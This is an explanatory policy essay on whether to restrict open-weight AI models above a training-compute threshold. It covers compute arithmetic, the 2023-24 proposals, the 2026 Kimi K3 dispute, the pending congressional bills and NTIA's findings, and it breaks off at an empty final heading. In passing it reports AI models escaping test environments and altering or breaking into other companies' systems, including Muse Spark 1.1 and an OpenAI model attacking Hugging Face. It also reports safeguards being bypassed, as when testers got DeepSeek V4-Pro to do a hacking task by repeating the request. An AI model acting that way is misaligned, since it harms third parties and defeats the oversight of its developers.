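# Restricting open-weight AI models above a compute threshold: costs, benefits and alternatives

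## Open weights, training compute and the forms a restriction can take

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Several of the world's most capable AI models are released this way, most of them by Chinese companies, while the leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Governments have argued for years over whether to limit the practice, and a recurring proposal is to restrict publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Supporters fear that criminals and hostile states will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Opponents argue that researchers, small firms and poorer countries would lose out, and doubt that one country's rule would stop anyone from getting the weights. Others would leave most releases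 unrestricted and focus on testing and on safeguards that keep working after publication.

### What publication hands over

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Whoever has the file and a short program to run it has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its servers, and customers send requests and get answers back.

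The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access levels between fully closed models and downloadable ones. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come chat applications, then programming interfaces, then interfaces that let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a small amount of their own data. Models whose weights can be downloaded are more open than all of these. "Open source" in the strict sense also requires the training code, the data and a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and no training code, so "open-weight" is the accurate term for them, as it is for most of what the press calls open source.

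Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private machines without sending prompts or documents to the developer, and pays only for the computing. The model also stays the same unless the holder changes it, whereas a closed provider can alter or retire a model that a customer has built a product around. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the UK government. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, lists these among the benefits of open weights, along with kinds of safety research that need access to the weights. A closed provider offers fine-tuning as a service, on its own terms. Someone who holds the weights can train the model in a minority language or the conventions of medical notes, but can just as well train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

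A model can be hard to run even for someone who has its weights. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but others need specialised hardware (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026). Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind much of the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips to run it (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). That puts it out of reach of a hobbyist with a gaming computer, but not of a company, a government or anyone able to rent the machines.

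While a model is closed, its developer can monitor requests for signs of abuse, screen inputs and outputs with filters called classifiers, ban users, fix weaknesses, and withdraw the model altogether. These measures all depend on controlling access, so publishing the weights ends them. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, chiefly the learned tendency to refuse, and AISI says such techniques are often easy to reverse. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply just by repeating the request a few times.

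A developer also cannot take back a release. Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites that host models, can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers. However, a determined misuser needs only one surviving copy. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and products built on the old version inherit its flaws.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights by mistake is harder to correct than withholding a safe model's. A developer that underestimates a closed model can add a filter the following week. Once it has published the weights, it cannot reverse a decision it based on the tests available at the time, even if someone later finds a better way to draw out dangerous abilities. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, though everyone who would have used the model has to go without it in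 the meantime. Much of the case for caution rests on this asymmetry, which matters only if the model can do serious harm.

A release restriction also covers only deliberate publication. Thieves who copied a closed developer's weights would escape the developer's controls as completely as people who download open weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they judge that some companies' security may not stop sophisticated attackers.

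### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters based on the error takes about four more.

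Meta disclosed the inputs needed to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the models it published in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the paper's figure for the training run. The rule also works for older models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Training Llama 3.1 405B therefore took about 120 times as much compute as training GPT-3.

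The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and California's law on frontier models sets one at 10^26. Neither law bans publishing the weights of models above its threshold. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two, at nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

A model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters, but the Chinese company trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the compute used to train GPT-3, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

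Conversely, a model can have trillions of parameters and still fall below a compute threshold. Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, and the standard estimate of training compute counts only those active parameters. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. With that many active parameters, training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens and reach 10^26 after some 160 trillion. If every parameter were active, 6 trillion tokens would be enough to pass 10^26.

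### From reporting duties to a ban

A compute threshold determines only which models a rule covers. Policymakers choose the requirements separately, and the options vary considerably in severity.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Can it keep weights from the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell officials about a training run or a planned release | No |
| Testing before release | Test for dangerous abilities and share the results | Only if a bad result has legal consequences |
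| Licensing | Obtain permission to publish | Yes, case by case |
| Delayed release | Keep the weights private for a set period | Yes, for a time |
| Ban above a threshold | Never publish the weights | Yes, whatever the tests show |

The last three are release restrictions, meaning rules that license, delay or forbid the publication of weights. The ranking is rough, because a licence that officials almost never grant amounts to a ban, and a three-month delay may burden a developer less than an open-ended licensing procedure.

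A test that a developer must pass before selling a model is in effect a licence. In August 2026 the White House adopted a framework under which companies may submit closed models for government review before release. As Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the scheme is voluntary, and its text rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a firmer approach, in which market access for both American and Chinese models could depend on passing tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. In the United States, licences for weights also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme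 should carry free-speech protections regardless.

The usual argument for delay is that it gives defenders time to prepare. If they can use the best closed models for some months before criminals get an open equivalent, they can find and repair weaknesses first. AISI already treats the existing lag between closed and open models as a window for such preparation, and a mandatory delay would lengthen it. Developers can also voluntarily choose a milder version, a staged release to progressively larger groups, which gives testers a chance to find problems while the developer can still act on them.

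Any of these rules could use a capability threshold, such as a measured level of ability at cyberattack, instead of a compute threshold. Any of them could also apply to users instead of developers. An American law against publishing weights binds American developers but not a company in Beijing, so measures against Chinese models generally target the American firms that would download, host or buy them.

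### Who publishes, and the dispute of July 2026

By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. American companies still release open-weight models too. OpenAI published two in August 2025, its first since 2019, but it keeps its strongest models closed.

Giving away the weights of an expensive model can make commercial sense. Kimi K3 drew so many customers that its developer, the start-up Moonshot AI, ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within days. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, observes that once the weights are public, other companies can host the model, which could then reach far more users than Moonshot could serve itself. It is uncertain whether Beijing will keep allowing such releases. In a July speech, President Xi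 Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. The company said the model trailed only the best American ones, though a joint British and American government evaluation soon placed its cyber abilities well below the frontier. K3 was cheap, and American businesses were already moving to Chinese models to save money. On July 20 Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

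Most of the ideas under discussion were a year old. In 2025 officials had considered adding Chinese labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. They had also considered a security advisory, new supply-chain rules, and an executive order requiring American hosts of Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation had blocked all four proposals, but some of those colleagues had since left.

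Within the week, the White House defended open weights in general but made a narrower complaint, accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such theft, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

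Dozens of technology companies meanwhile signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic did not, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On July 27, its chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he instead wanted tighter control of advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Moonshot posted the weights also on July 27, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by The Decoder. In August it left open models out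 of its framework, but its policy on Chinese open models remained unsettled.

None of the measures in these reports was based on training compute. The dispute was at least as much about China, prices and intellectual property as about danger, so the positions people took in it are not a reliable guide to their views on a threshold that would apply to American and Chinese developers alike.

### Two upsides that the debate mixes

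A rule against publishing weights still lets a developer train a model and sell access to it, so the benefits lost are those that depend on the weights being public. Advocates of open release often cite AI's benefits for medicine, science and education. These are real, but a closed model can deliver many of them.

Bengio and colleagues give a fair list of the benefits of open weights. People who can't afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model can study one and build on it. They can adapt it to languages and trades that its developer neglected. More outsiders can look for flaws, and organisations can use the model while keeping sensitive records on their own machines.

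One can separate the benefit of open weights from the benefit of AI in general by asking what the user would do if only closed models were available. A hospital that wants help with its notes could probably buy a closed service, though it would lose some privacy and some control over its costs. Speakers of a language that no closed provider serves well might have no alternative, in which case losing the weights would mean losing most of what AI could have done for them.

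On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs are based on the prices each developer advertised for its own service. DeepSeek could have charged the same without publishing its weights, so the whole difference can't be credited to openness. Publishing the weights does let rival hosts sell the identical model, which makes it harder for the developer to raise the price later.

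## The case for restricting open release above a compute threshold

Supporters of restriction mostly accept that open weights have helped researchers and small companies. What worries them is a future model that could guide a small group through a biological attack or break into the systems that run a power grid. They want a rule in place before anyone trains such a model. Their argument has five steps:

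1. A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, at dangerous tasks as well as useful ones.
4. Some of these capabilities help attackers more than defenders.
5. Above some level of training compute, therefore, a developer should have to show that a model is safe before publishing it.

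Few people dispute the first step in the case for restriction. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, assumes it and asks what the law can still control after a model's weights are published.

It is nearly as well established that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that this sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who used a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed. Yoon told the model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered. It is less clear whether the answer would have helped anyone, since scientists first synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and published their method.

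MacCarthy adds that users can also strip safety features from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. He concludes that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because users can remove them. Safeguards are easier to protect in a closed model, though, because its developer can inspect a fine-tuning job and close the customer's account.

If safeguards come off so easily, a developer would have to show that its model lacks the dangerous ability even after someone has fine-tuned it, or that restoring the ability would cost more than an attacker could afford. Showing that the released version refuses dangerous requests would not be enough. The standard would be much higher than the one a closed model has to meet.

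A regulator can know early how much compute a model will use, because developers plan their computing budgets before training starts. The model's abilities can be measured only once there is something to test. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, defined regulated models broadly because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training, so a definition that includes every dangerous model will also include some harmless ones. Compute is a rough guide to danger, but on this view it is good enough for a first screen, provided that harmless models get through quickly.

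The case for restriction depends mainly on the claim that attackers gain more from a published model than defenders do. If defenders gained as much, there would be little reason to stop its release. Supporters point to biology, where a pathogen can spread within weeks and a vaccine takes months at best, but the evidence is less one-sided for cyberattacks.

The case for restriction also depends on who should bear the burden of proof. In 2024 NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, proposed that officials collect evidence on the risks and benefits of open models and on the gap between open and proprietary ones, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks were significant enough to justify a change of policy. Under that approach, developers could keep publishing model weights until the government had a case for stopping them. Supporters of restriction want developers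 of the largest models to justify release beforehand, because evidence of serious harm might arrive only after the weights are public.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They said developers should assess the risks before deciding, and look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers controlled access. They also said governments should step in when the stakes are high enough. The paper bases the release decision on an assessment of the particular model, so its case does not depend on any one compute figure.

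Several advocacy groups proposed specific thresholds. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, sent NTIA proposed rules for "powerful AI systems" in response to a request for comment. It suggested that a model should qualify if it met any one of three criteria: more than about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, a large number of parameters (80 billion was the example), or a score above roughly 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The group described 10^23 FLOP as approximately the compute used to train GPT-3, but the true figure is about three times that.

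The Future Society, a think tank that advises European and American policymakers, proposed a similar threshold in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*. It defined "Type 2" models as those trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, or scoring between 68% and 88% on MMLU. Their providers would have had to monitor each model continuously and be able to roll it back or shut it down after deployment. Nobody can do either after publishing a model's weights, so the proposal would have ruled out open release of these models without an explicit ban.

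The Center for AI Policy proposed a higher threshold. By January 2024 it wanted to treat models as high-risk if they took more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train or scored above 85% on MMLU, and to forbid developers from publishing their weights. It followed this with a model bill in 2024 that would have created a new federal agency and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern, with the medium level starting at 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The bill left the agency to define the threshold for "extremely high concern" systems, which nobody would be allowed to build or deploy for the time being.

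An open release would have had trouble getting a permit under that bill, which called for a plan to prevent use of the model in places without adequate AI safety laws. Someone who posts weights on the internet can't control where they are used. According to one critic who read the draft, the agency could also tighten the permit rules almost at will but had to produce formal findings before loosening them. This asymmetry follows from the argument about irreversible mistakes, but it would also make an overly strict rule slow to correct.

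These thresholds look low partly because the people who proposed them expected the compute needed for a given ability to keep falling. The Center for AI Safety wanted its threshold updated, which in practice means lowered, as algorithms improved. A commenter on the Center for AI Policy's plans gave the example of a model that becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP with current methods. If better algorithms double what each operation achieves every year, the gain after ten years is 2^10, or about a thousandfold, so 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train an equally dangerous model. The commenter suggested announcing a threshold that halves each year.

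By the same arithmetic, a threshold that keeps falling while computing gets cheaper will eventually cover most people who train language models, although advocates often promised that the rules would affect only a handful of companies. The commenter thought this was unavoidable within five to ten years and that the Center should say so.

### Would the rules have banned Llama 2?

In January 2024 a pseudonymous critic, 1a3orn, reviewed these documents and found that several organisations had proposed banning models already in public use, despite a common reassurance that nobody in AI safety had. The usual example was Llama 2, a family of models that Meta published in July 2023 and that thousands of developers and researchers had since adapted.

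The claim is easy to check with the rule of thumb for training compute. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon 180B, published by a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model released later, shows where the thresholds would fall today.

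| Proposal | Line (FLOP) | Llama 2 70B (8.4 × 10^23) | Qwen3-8B (1.7 × 10^24) | Falcon 180B (3.8 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10^23 | Above | Above | Above |
| The Future Society, Type 2 | 10^23 | Above | Above | Above |
| Center for AI Policy, model bill, medium concern | 10^24 | Below | Above | Above |
| Center for AI Policy, high risk | 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Above |

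1a3orn was right about Llama 2 under the two lowest thresholds, and right about Falcon under all of them. Some campaigners wanted to go further. PauseAI, a protest group, suggested requiring approval for training runs above a certain size, for example a billion parameters, which would have covered even the smallest Llama 2 model. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, had called on the government to stop the release of Llama 2.

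The Center for AI Policy faced similar complaints when it launched in 2023. It replied that it would exempt existing open models, since trying to recall them was hopeless, and that it was still working on its thresholds. It also said that critics had misread the definition, which set out the models an agency would have legal authority over. The agency would leave many of those models alone, and a fast track would clear plainly harmless ones. Under later versions, developers in the lower tiers would only have to submit reports.

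Exempting existing models answers the complaint about Llama 2 but not 1a3orn's other charge, that the rules would hold open models at roughly their current level. The Center more or less conceded this in its reply. It considered open release at the frontier dangerous and wanted to stop open models from advancing further. Under its threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, Meta could not have published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, because training that model took nearly thirteen times as much compute.

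The history of these thresholds is also a reason not to trust any particular figure. Within about a year of each other, groups with similar concerns chose thresholds that differed by a factor of thirty, and an 8-billion-parameter model that runs on a good laptop now exceeds the lower ones in training compute. This doesn't refute the argument for having a threshold, but supporters need either a way of choosing one that would not have restricted Llama 2 or a reason to think that restricting it would have done more good than harm.

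### The bills of late 2026

By late 2026 several members of Congress wanted developers to show that their models were safe before release. Earlier proposals were largely about what people might do with a published model, but these members were worried about models acting outside their developers' control. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Representative Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Many of the models in these incidents were closed.

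Advocacy groups had also stopped putting a release restriction first. In September a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, wrote to Senate leaders to call for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), mentions neither open weights nor a compute threshold. The signatories presented their demands as a minimum, so some may still favour a release restriction.

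The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill from the year before, is closer to the original idea. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for what ObjectSecurity, a security company, describes as high-compute models. Developers could not deploy a covered model without meeting the programme's obligations, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of deployment, as reproduced on congress.wiki, includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". A developer that posted weights without going through the programme would face the same fines as one that sold access.

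*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress at the start of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still adopt its own release restriction. The comparison gives no compute figures and does not discuss published weights, so the points below about open models are inferred from how each bill is meant to work.

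Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence. He introduced it on December 3, and his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its target as the "most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Advance approval suits open weights best of the available tools because it applies while the developer still has the only copy. It also most clearly raises the free-speech problem that Vagle identifies.

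The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are Jacobs, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, and it is the only one of the three with support from both parties. When they released an outline in November, Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.

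Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most of the remaining measures would take 18 months to start. An order to halt an open model is useful only before its weights are public, so during those 18 months officials would have to spot a dangerous release in advance, without the testing system meant to warn them.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability covered downloaded copies, open developers would be responsible for software they could not monitor or fix. 1a3orn had listed such changes among the ways to end open release without banning it. The effect on open release would depend largely on whether the final text distinguished downloaded copies from models that developers run themselves.

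The draft SAFE AI Act could make compute a basis for regulation again. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", the most obvious of which is training compute. Such a limit would restrict what companies train, whether or not they meant to publish it.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. She introduced the original version in July with the California Republican Jay Obernolte and others, and its requirements varied with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which counted a company as a frontier developer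 only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A revenue test spares start-ups and universities, but it could also miss a well-funded laboratory that gave away a very powerful model and earned almost nothing from it.

MacCarthy thinks any such law should name open-weight models explicitly, because the White House left them out of its review scheme in August. He calls banning open models in general "a terrible idea", but wants mandatory reviews to be "accompanied by a ban on dangerous AI models that have failed". His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from the tests its predecessor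 would face. He would still require developers to show safety first, but he doesn't assume that training compute should decide which developers have to.

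## The case for leaving open release unrestricted

Opponents of restriction can accept that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards. They argue that people set on serious harm will find a capable model anyway, so a ban would mostly take models away from people who meant no harm. They think governments should punish harmful uses, help defenders, and worry more about the few companies whose best models no outsider can inspect.

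### The industry letter of July 2026

Technology companies put this case to Washington in an open letter dated July 24, 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Microsoft's later copy lists about 270 organisations.

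The signatories begin with the familiar benefits of access, competition and customer control. They argue that organisations needn't pay frontier-model prices for every routine task, and that customers can change hosts without losing what they have built. They also argue that open weights make cloud companies, chip makers and application builders compete, along with model developers.

Little of this is disputed. Amodei, who did not sign, agreed about access and control, and about competition "at least for some use cases".

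The safety claims are more controversial. The signatories concede that open weights carry real risks, but they argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company's staff would miss. Closed models also carry risks, since thieves can steal them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If the economy depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

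The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and use narrow legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models. The letter contains nothing about compute thresholds, biological weapons or China. The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, but the signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and once an open model has caused harm, it is too late to withdraw it.

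Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers to run them on. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the familiar strategy of "commoditizing a complement", or making one product cheap so that people buy more of another that goes with it. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise pay closed developers' prices. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) points out that both firms signed, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobby group whose founding they led in 2025.

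OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, since both depend on selling access to closed models. But both also publish some weaker models, and Google has a cloud business. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything, so they gave up little by signing. Anthropic's refusal to sign also fits its commercial interests. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. The arguments may still be sound, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for them.

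### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The claim that broad access helps defenders is most plausible for software. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argued in July 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects need admission to a closed developer's security programme to find all the bugs they could. People with the right connections can already use frontier models, and people with enough money can train an open model further to find bugs. Restricting open models would make this worse for volunteers, who maintain much of the code that everyone else relies on.

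When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The attacking model was closed, so a restriction on open weights would not have prevented the attack and might have removed part of the defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

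The signatories' comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. A programmer can read source code to find and fix a faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, as Huxiu notes. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on testing how the model behaves. Having the weights allows more kinds of tests than a closed interface does, but even thorough testing can miss a dangerous ability.

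Amodei disputed the claim about defenders in his reply on the Anthropic website, writing that it was at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, and said that testing before release should settle such questions.

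Opponents of restriction make a different argument about biology. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that text is not the main obstacle to building biological weapons. An attacker also needs laboratory access, materials and hands-on skill, and has to get past companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Closed models can also supply much of the same text. If this is right, attackers gain little from open models, but it doesn't follow that defenders gain more. Amodei was also writing about models more capable than today's, which might supply some of the missing skill.

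The letter's claim is more convincing for software, where a company can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers, though many owners will install it late.

### Regulating deployment instead of release

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024), a researcher who helped develop an early method for fine-tuning language models, proposed a way to regulate AI without regulating publication. He was responding to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that year.

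Howard defines release as making a model's weights and code available to others, and deployment as running them in a system that people or other software can use, such as ChatGPT. A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, and even then it only turns one list of numbers into another. Harm becomes possible when someone connects the outputs to the world, such as by letting a model send messages or decide who receives a welfare payment. Howard would therefore regulate deployment, including a company's internal use of its own models, and leave release unrestricted.

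The choice matters because the two kinds of rule affect different companies. Closed developers rarely release their models, so a rule on release barely affects them, and they can keep selling products built on those models. An open developer can't comply with a rule that requires it to prove its model safe before release, because anyone can retrain the model afterwards. Howard concludes that such a rule would in practice ban open models above the bill's compute threshold, although Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that open developers would be able to comply.

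One of his examples is Dolphin, a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B. The fine-tuning took about 0.03% as long as the original training, but it completely changed the model's answers about Taiwan and the Uyghurs. Under an amendment Wiener had announced, the original developer would have escaped liability only if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computation. Dolphin's fine-tuning fell far below that threshold, so Alibaba, which developed Qwen, would have been responsible for Dolphin's behaviour. This is a good objection to the liability rule, but supporters of restriction also point out how little training it takes to change a released model.

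Howard mostly proposed rewording the bill. Under his wording, it would cover "systems" instead of "models" and count the total compute of every model in a system, including merged and fine-tuned versions. Regulators could then require human oversight, appeals procedures and automatic checks on inputs and outputs. He later learned from the staff of a California legislative committee that the bill's definition had always been meant to cover systems.

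Regulating deployment works well against a bank whose lending model discriminates, because the bank has an address and assets and an inspector can examine its system. It works badly against a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members, a foreign intelligence service, or a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. Howard concedes that such regulation "can't actually control what people do" and can only define what is illegal. With people beyond the law's reach, the developer's decision to publish may be the last point where the law can make a difference.

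Officials could narrow this gap by regulating the companies that rent out computing power. Anyone who rents chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3 is using a company that may be within their jurisdiction. Such regulation wouldn't help against attackers using models small enough to run at home, or against a government with its own data centres.

### What NTIA concluded in 2024

The Biden administration considered leaving open release alone but chose to monitor it. President Biden ordered a study from NTIA, the telecommunications agency. The resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban then would have made it harder to gather evidence, because researchers learn about open models by using them.

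However, NTIA did not endorse a hands-off policy. The *Policy Approaches* chapter of its report warned that such a policy would limit the government's ability to understand the risks or prepare for them. NTIA wanted to monitor closed models as well, and to compel audits where appropriate.

In its *Recommendations* chapter, NTIA says officials should consider intervening once the marginal risks of open models, meaning the harm they add beyond existing technology, substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. It advises officials to treat the abilities of closed models as an early sign of what open ones will soon do, and to track the "policymaking runway", the time open models take to match a new ability of the best closed ones. For weapons, NTIA's *Appendix* gives the example of AI enabling more people to build one and reducing the size of the team they would need.

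Some of this evidence has since appeared. Hedlin cites AISI's July 2026 estimate that the runway for cyber abilities is four to seven months. That is much shorter than the 18 months most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take to start. NTIA's definition of a worrying model included one that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April with warnings about what would happen if such abilities spread.

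It is much less clear that the harm outweighs the benefits. Lambert is a prominent advocate of open models, and his publication, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter. Before "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He still largely stands by that view but says he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for a costly change in how the industry maintains software.

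Nobody can say whether these developments meet NTIA's test, because the agency offered its template only to illustrate the process and left the thresholds to later officials. NTIA also recognised that evidence might arrive only after a dangerous model was public, and that restrictions work best if imposed before any open model has the ability in question, which is no longer possible for cyber abilities at the level of GLM-5.3. The 2024 report therefore gives little support to unrestricted release in 2026. It supports monitoring with a threshold for action.

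### Restriction and the concentration of power

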